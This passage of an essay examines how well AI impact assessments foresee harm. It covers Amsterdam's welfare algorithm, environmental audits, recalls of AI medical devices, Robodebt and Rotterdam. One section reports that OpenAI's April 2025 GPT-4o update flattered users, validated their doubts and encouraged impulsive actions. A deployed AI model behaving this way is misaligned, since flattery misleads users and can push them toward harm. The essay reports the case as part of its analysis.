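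The journalists' data also have limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some results for the reweighted model differed from those in its own bias report. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers and found the overall picture unchanged. The totals cover one characteristic at a time, so they cannot show whether the model treated migrant women worse than other women, as de Zwart had feared.

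In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Elected councillors agreed with the decision the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Why the earlier test misled

The excess of flags is easier to explain. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and had labelled more than half of them as worth investigating. In ordinary work, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. Suppose that half the training cases and 7% of new applications needed investigating, and that the scores were accurate for the training cases. A score of 0.56 would then mean a 56% chance that a past case needed investigating, but only about a 9% chance for a new application. To flag only applications with at least a 56% chance, the city would have had to raise the threshold to about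 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low. It is unclear why the city did not raise it after the trial on recent applications.

The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding what was "investigation-worthy" left room for subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been too quick to suspect people in some group, the model could learn the same bias, and a test against the same labels would count some of the resulting flags as correct.

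Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. Reweighting may have overcorrected. It removed a difference between nationalities found in past investigations, and that difference may have been smaller among 2023 applicants. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighting made two groups' miss rates more alike, but partly by missing more cases in the group with the higher base rate. When that group was a minority, its miss rate rose by six percentage points, which accounted for about three-quarters of the apparent improvement, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The simulations show that reweighting can shift errors from one group to another without anyone noticing, but they don't establish that this happened in Amsterdam.

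Chance is another possible explanation. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged about 10% of the men, a gap of 22% or more between the sexes would arise by chance about one time in six. Investigators may also have judged cases differently in the pilot, or different kinds of people may have applied. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, which is weaker than proving it.

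### A failed prediction or a successful test?

Critics can fairly say the assessments failed. The city followed nearly all the usual advice, and several expert bodies approved a model that then missed its main goals. The Participation Council had warned of discrimination, though it did not foresee that the model would wrongly flag more Dutch people.

Testing in stages also worked. The city found the first model's bias in a trial without consequences, before it could hurt anyone, and the second model's problems in the live pilot, after about 1,600 applications. If the city had relied on its assessments and skipped the pilot, it might have used the reweighted model on every applicant for years.

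But before going live, the city could also have run the reweighted model on several months of new applications, again without consequences, and had investigators check the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. This would probably have revealed the excess flags, and perhaps the reversed bias, without exposing anyone to a needless investigation. The city would still have needed the live stage to see how staff responded to real flags and whether they could handle the workload. In that stage, it could have randomly assigned some applications to the old procedure. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model instead replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so the city could not compare the two on bias.

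The pilot therefore did not show that Smart Check was less fair than the caseworkers, who had also been more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the pilot meant returning to that biased process. The city has promised a report on its caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

Someone also has to be willing to stop a project. De Koning's team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told councillors that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with such a bias. An official who did not have to answer to elected critics might have given the team the extra time.

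Better results would not have satisfied some opponents, because a bias test cannot settle whether governments should use risk-profiling algorithms at all. De Zwart questions whether a city should use people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine for public officials, reports that the human-rights organisation wants to ban governments from using these algorithms. De Zwart suggested that the city instead build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Someone wrongly flagged by such a system might lose a few minutes reading an unnecessary letter.

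## How well do assessments anticipate the harms that occur?

Nobody knows how well AI impact assessments predict harm, because no published study has compared the predictions in a set of them with what happened once the systems were in use. Amsterdam's welfare algorithm allows such a comparison, but only for one system. Tests of tools that suggest possible harms don't show whether the predictions come true. Tang and colleagues, for example, measured whether suggestions looked relevant but did not check whether harm followed. The closest evidence comes from environmental assessments, medical device recalls, and comparisons between the risks people write down and the incidents reported in the news.

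### What a fair test needs

To test how well it predicted the harms of an AI system, a benefits office would need a dated list of predictions, written before launch, and a record of the harms that occurred. Suppose it listed 20 kinds of harm, and eight kinds occurred in the first two years, including six from the list. The office then predicted 75% of the kinds of harm that occurred (six of eight), and 30% of its predictions came true (six of 20).

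To judge its assessment, an office needs to know what share of the harms that occurred were on its list, and what share of the listed harms occurred. If eight harms occurred, an office that listed 200 might have included all eight, but only 4% of its list would have occurred and staff would not have known which entries to prepare for. Vague entries inflate both figures, since "unfair outcomes" matches almost any complaint, so somebody who did not write the list should decide what counts as a match. The office also has to look for harm, because any harm it fails to record will make its list seem more complete than it was.

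If the office attaches a probability to each harm, it can use a stricter measure from weather forecasting, the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

p is the predicted probability, and o is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not. A harm that the office rated 70% likely adds 0.09 to the sum if it occurs and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

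The list has to be dated because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after learning that it happened. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Whichever ending they were given, they judged it more likely than did people who were told no ending. After an eviction, a line in the assessment about delayed payments will look like a clear warning, even though it was one of 20 lines when the assessment was written.

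### When a good assessment looks like a false alarm

Suppose the office predicts that holding payments will delay 200 valid claims a year. It therefore sends reminder letters and keeps paying, and only ten families suffer a delay. Comparing 200 with ten makes the assessment look alarmist, although it may have been right and prevented most of the harm.

The office can avoid this confusion by recording two predictions, such as 200 delays with the hold and 15 with the letters. It can compare the second prediction directly with its records. The first is harder to check, but because the model still produces scores, the office can count the valid applications that the old rule would have held. If it couldn't do that, it would have to introduce the safeguard earlier in some randomly chosen cases and compare them with the rest.

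If an official refuses a system because of its assessment, nobody can check whether the predicted harms would have occurred. A study of systems in use covers only those that someone judged acceptable, so it will leave out some of the most useful warnings.

Canada's published assessments would be a reasonable place to start. They mostly contain answers and scores and don't list specific harms. A researcher could still test whether systems with higher scores later drew more complaints and successful appeals per decision, but the complaint and appeal data would be hard to get because departments don't publish them with the assessments.

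### What the environmental audits found

Researchers have compared environmental forecasts with outcomes since the 1980s. A US team found 1,105 forecasts in 29 impact statements from the 1970s, for projects such as dams, roads and nuclear plants. Fewer than a quarter of the forecasts contained numbers, and only one gave a numerical probability, which is needed to calculate a Brier score. The team checked 239 of the forecasts against what had happened.

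Some forecasts were so vague that they could hardly be proved wrong. The assessors of a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota, wrote that local schools had room for the extra pupils. The nearest school had shrunk from almost 600 pupils to about 300, so its enrolment could have doubled without contradicting them. A more definite forecast, made before a housing estate was built near a firing range in Virginia, ruled out any possibility of bullets overshooting the range. In April 1983 a few dozen stray bullets hit houses and gardens there.

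Later audits in Australia and Britain used different methods. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (Wood, Dipper and Jones, 2000) reports the British audit.

| Audit | What the researchers checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1987 | 239 impacts of 29 projects | 27% close to the forecast; 27% within the range of a vague forecast; 6% plainly inconsistent with it; the rest in between |
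| Australia, 1991 | Only predictions with testable numbers | Average accuracy of 44% |
| Britain, 2000 | 865 predictions for 28 projects | 44% accurate or nearly so; 12% inaccurate; 44% impossible to check |

Wood and colleagues report that 79% of the 488 predictions they could check were accurate or nearly so. That is a fair description of those predictions, but a planner reading a new statement can't assume that four in five of its claims will hold, since almost half may be too vague or too poorly documented to check. The Australian figure measures how close predicted values came to actual ones, so it can't be compared with either British percentage.

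Assessors seldom missed an effect completely. The US team found three impacts missing from the statements and five badly understated. The British audit found six unpredicted impacts in 28 projects. EIANZ's *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, a summary by an Australian and New Zealand professional body, also describes complete omissions as rare, but over- and under-prediction as common. The counts of omissions are probably too low, because nobody measured the effects they had not expected, and the researchers relied partly on interviews to find them.

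Some predictions underestimated the harm. In Australia, predictions were less accurate where the damage was worse than expected (33%) than where it was as expected or milder (53%). In the US audit, forecasts about controversial impacts were the least accurate. CHANS Lab, an environmental research group in Canada, reviewed assessments from seven places, including Brazil, Canada and New Zealand. It found that assessors consistently expected few or no significant impacts, even though the projects varied widely in type and size. This consistency suggests that something other than the evidence influenced their conclusions.

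AI assessments have not been tested against the harms that later occur. The closest such test is a study of wind farms, *Weak Relationship Between Risk Assessment Studies and Recorded Mortality in Wind Farms*, which compared the risk to birds estimated in 53 assessments with the deaths recorded at 20 wind farms after they were built. The estimates of risk had no relationship to the number of deaths. The number of birds crossing the area before construction was weakly linked to the number that died, but only for griffon vultures and kestrels.

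The assessors had assumed that twice as many birds would mean twice as many collisions. They had also assessed each wind farm as a whole, although the danger depends on the surroundings of individual turbines. Someone assessing an AI system can make the same mistake by estimating one error rate for all applicants when the errors fall mostly on seasonal workers.

It is unclear whether AI assessors would predict harms better or worse than dam assessors did. A supplier's update can change an AI system overnight, and assessors have less past experience to draw on than there was with dams by the 1970s. But they can test their predictions in advance in a way that isn't possible with a dam, which affects the river as soon as it operates. An office can run a model on real applications for six months without acting on the results, and assessors can compare those results with what they predicted.

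### Recalls of AI medical devices

In a recall, a manufacturer withdraws or corrects a faulty device. The checks before release missed the fault, though the device may not have injured anyone. If early testing helps anticipate problems, manufacturers should recall fewer of the devices they tested on patients or patients' data.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device.

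Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance. Of all the devices, about 3.4% had a recall in their first year, and the risk then fell to roughly 1.5% a year over the next two years. Problems thus tend to surface early, when a longer trial might have caught them.

A follow-up supports the link less strongly. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 903 devices:

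| Clinical study before authorisation | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Recall rates differ threefold between devices with and without a clinical study, but the gap shrinks after adjusting for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimate a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. Both estimates are very uncertain, ranging from about 1% to well over 10%. Much of the recall risk came from hardware. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

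The adjusted figures may understate the value of testing because Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If poor testing leads to problems, and problems lead to recalls, this adjustment removes part of the effect they were looking for. They concluded that missing study information raises the risk, but they used a fairly weak standard, requiring only an 80% probability that the risk was higher. The estimated increase was 39%, and the range of plausible values included a slight decrease. The two studies also draw on largely the same FDA list, so their findings are not independent.

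Most clinical studies would miss problems with how people use a device, such as staff not operating the software as its maker expected. Users reported such problems for 31 devices, and manufacturers recalled 12 of those. Tests on stored scans cannot reveal these problems. According to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, most of the clinical studies that manufacturers reported used past data, and only 2% involved randomised trials. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* likewise finds that hardly any cleared devices have been tested prospectively to see whether patients do better.

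Neither recall study shows how well assessments anticipate harms, because neither examined whether the manufacturers had listed the fault in advance. A company can predict a fault in writing and still release the device, or avoid a recall because thorough testing let it find and fix a fault nobody had predicted.

### Documented risks and recorded incidents

Developers often publish a model card, a document describing what an AI model is for and where it may fail. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,181 model cards collected from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content. Most still contained the template's request to fill them in. Only about 2% of all the cards had a substantive description of risks, and many of those descriptions were copied from one another.

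One study compared 2,863 distinct risks described by developers with 967 risks from academic work and 869 events in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety failures and bias, which account for more than half of the recorded incidents. Academics gave more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together account for fewer than 15% of incidents. Both groups said little about fraud and manipulation, though these are common among the incidents. This is probably because such harms depend on how people choose to use a model, which its developer cannot observe in a test.

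This comparison shows which subjects people neglect, but it does not test whether a model's card predicted that model's later harms, because it only compares each category's share of the lists with its share of the incidents. If 30% of documented risks and 30% of incidents concerned bias, the two figures would agree even if none of the biased systems' cards mentioned it. The academics may also be right about harms that are slow or hard to attribute, because a gradual loss of public trust produces no single event for a newspaper to report.

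The reports that come with the largest models have gaps too. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They checked how these covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, energy use and the working conditions of people who label data. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they cannot measure what a company spends on electricity or pays its data workers. Developers told the researchers that they gave such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators wanted them.

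A company may test for bias without publishing the result, so the absence of a published evaluation does not prove that the company overlooked the harm. The effect on a deployer such as the benefits office is similar, however, because the office cannot use results it has not seen.

Even a full set of these evaluations would leave out what Schwartz and colleagues call second-order effects, the longer-term consequences of people using a system, such as eligible families giving up on benefits. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities drawn up after a conference of more than 100 AI specialists, describes forecasting AI's effects on society as very challenging and one of the most central goals of risk assessment. It says better forecasting methods still need to be developed.

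### The ChatGPT update that nobody tested for flattery

Whether better foresight would have prevented a harm depends on why the organisation failed to prevent it. In the case of OpenAI's flattering chatbot, the company had not tested for flattery.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version agreed with users too readily. By OpenAI's account, it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update three days later and explained itself in two articles. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, appeared on 2 May.

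OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Some of its expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured flattery. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had already published rules against its models flattering users, and researchers had been writing about the problem for years. Anyone judging OpenAI's foresight by its documents alone would have counted flattery as a predicted harm. But the company had no measurement of flattery and no rule that a bad result would stop the release.

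The user trial was a poor substitute because people tend to like being flattered. A more flattering version may get better ratings, so the harm could be mistaken for a success. OpenAI thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed to the problem. It later said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the ratings were good. The testers' remarks could have been enough to delay the release, but that is a judgement made in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about versions that turn out to be fine.

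### Robodebt and the warnings that officials set aside

The Australian government introduced the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to claim back welfare payments, using simple arithmetic without machine learning. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and, if the person had not supplied payslips, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her income for the year was A$13,000, or A$500 a fortnight on average. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$500 in every fortnight, even when she had truthfully reported earning nothing, and would demand money back.

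Averaging income in this way is an obvious problem for people who work irregular hours, and officials saw it too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found that the Department of Social Services had legal advice in late 2014 that the method did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet ministers a few months later nevertheless said no new legislation was needed. Frontline staff later warned that many debts were wrong. In 2018 an outside law firm also advised that the method was unlawful, and the department left that advice in draft.

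The government stopped relying on averaging alone in late 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

A longer list of harms would have changed little here, because the people in charge already had the most important objection in writing. Giving someone outside the project the power to refuse it, or requiring the department to publish its legal advice, would have helped. Hindsight bias is less of a concern than usual because the commission could rely on documents dated before the launch. Those documents contained a prediction that the method would be unlawful, but no estimate of how many people it would hurt.

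### Did anyone look in Rotterdam?

From 2018 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built it from records of past fraud cases, using 315 variables for each person. In March 2023 Lighthouse Reports and WIRED published the results of running the model on realistic profiles. A mother from outside the Netherlands with money problems was among the people it rated riskiest, and her score rose if she was young and spoke little Dutch.

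van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the city could have found this bias before launch by reading the list of variables. The list included enrolment in language courses, neighbourhood, household composition, past partners and several items related to motherhood. In a country where officials had long regarded single migrant mothers with suspicion, these variables and the past cases would carry that suspicion into the model.

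This is a persuasive reason to investigate, but a list of variables doesn't show how a model uses them. Many of the 315 variables look troubling, but some of those may hardly affect the score. Conversely, Amsterdam left nationality out of its model and still found a difference between nationalities. An easy direct test of the 315-variable model would have been to score the same invented person twice, changing only her language skills or whether she had children.

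Rotterdam is the best-known example of a city that may not have looked for bias in its system before using it. Van Schie and colleagues show that someone could have found the bias, but they don't establish whether anyone at the city tried before 2018. Rotterdam's audit office did examine the system later, and warned in 2021 that the model's data could lead to biased results. The chapter says in one place that the system ended in 2021 and in another that it ended in 2023. If the earlier date is right, the audit office deserves more credit than the journalists for ending it. In either case, the known scrutiny came about three years after the scoring began, too late for people the city had already investigated.

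### Are assessments worth doing if they predict poorly?

Defenders of impact assessment reply that prediction is only part of its purpose. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) write that in environmental planning it also forces a "hard look" at a project's effects and helps the organisations involved to coordinate. An assessment may also lead someone to change the design or refuse the project, and it may leave a record that others can use.

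There is some evidence that assessments lead to design changes. The US audit of environmental statements included 35 promises to reduce damage, such as monitoring the vibration from underwater blasting near fuel tanks. These promises were more reliable than the other forecasts, and the team rated 22 of the 35 as closely fulfilled. Agencies also carried out 15 of the 16 safeguards that the team noted as side issues in other forecasts. Agencies seem to have kept their written promises even when they could not predict the effects of their projects. However, courts could enforce the environmental law, and the agencies might have taken some of these measures without that law.

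For AI, the evidence comes mostly from people who carry out assessments. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reviews ten years of work by the auditing organisation Eticas in Latin America, Africa and Asia. It reports that every system examined had room for improvement and that every engagement produced recommendations, such as correcting risk scores or publishing a system's performance for different groups. One development bank adopted Eticas's method for screening AI projects as a permanent internal tool. However, auditors have an interest in finding their own work useful, and recommendations only protect people if they are carried out.

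The same paper describes two audits that were never released. Eticas completed one in 2020, on a national system that scored 3.9 million children for their risk of abuse or neglect. The audit found that the model in practice detected poverty and often scored children unlike any in its training data. The other audit covered a national job-matching system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that audits provide accountability only when they are published.

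An examination helped to stop a face recognition system in Buenos Aires. The city used the system to find fugitives, and the law restricted it to people on a wanted list. Two civil-society organisations sued, and a court ordered technical experts to examine the system. The experts found searches for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the system was declared unconstitutional in 2022. Because the examination took place after deployment and by court order, it is better evidence for inspections with legal force than for forms that a deployer fills in beforehand.

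None of these examples includes a comparison with similar projects that had no assessment, so they cannot show how many of the changes would have happened anyway. *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)* (2026) reports that more than 190 countries now have some form of environmental assessment law. It still lists poor follow-up among the weaknesses of the field, which after half a century does not routinely check its own results.

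Poor predictions matter more for some uses of an assessment than for others. If a planner chooses between two wind farm sites using estimates of bird deaths that have no relationship to actual deaths, the assessment is useless for that choice and may give false confidence. The same is true of a council that approves a welfare model because its assessors expect few wrong selections. But a promise to keep paying families during a check protects them even if the estimate of 200 delays was badly wrong. An office that doubts its forecasts should therefore prefer safeguards that work across a wide range of error rates.
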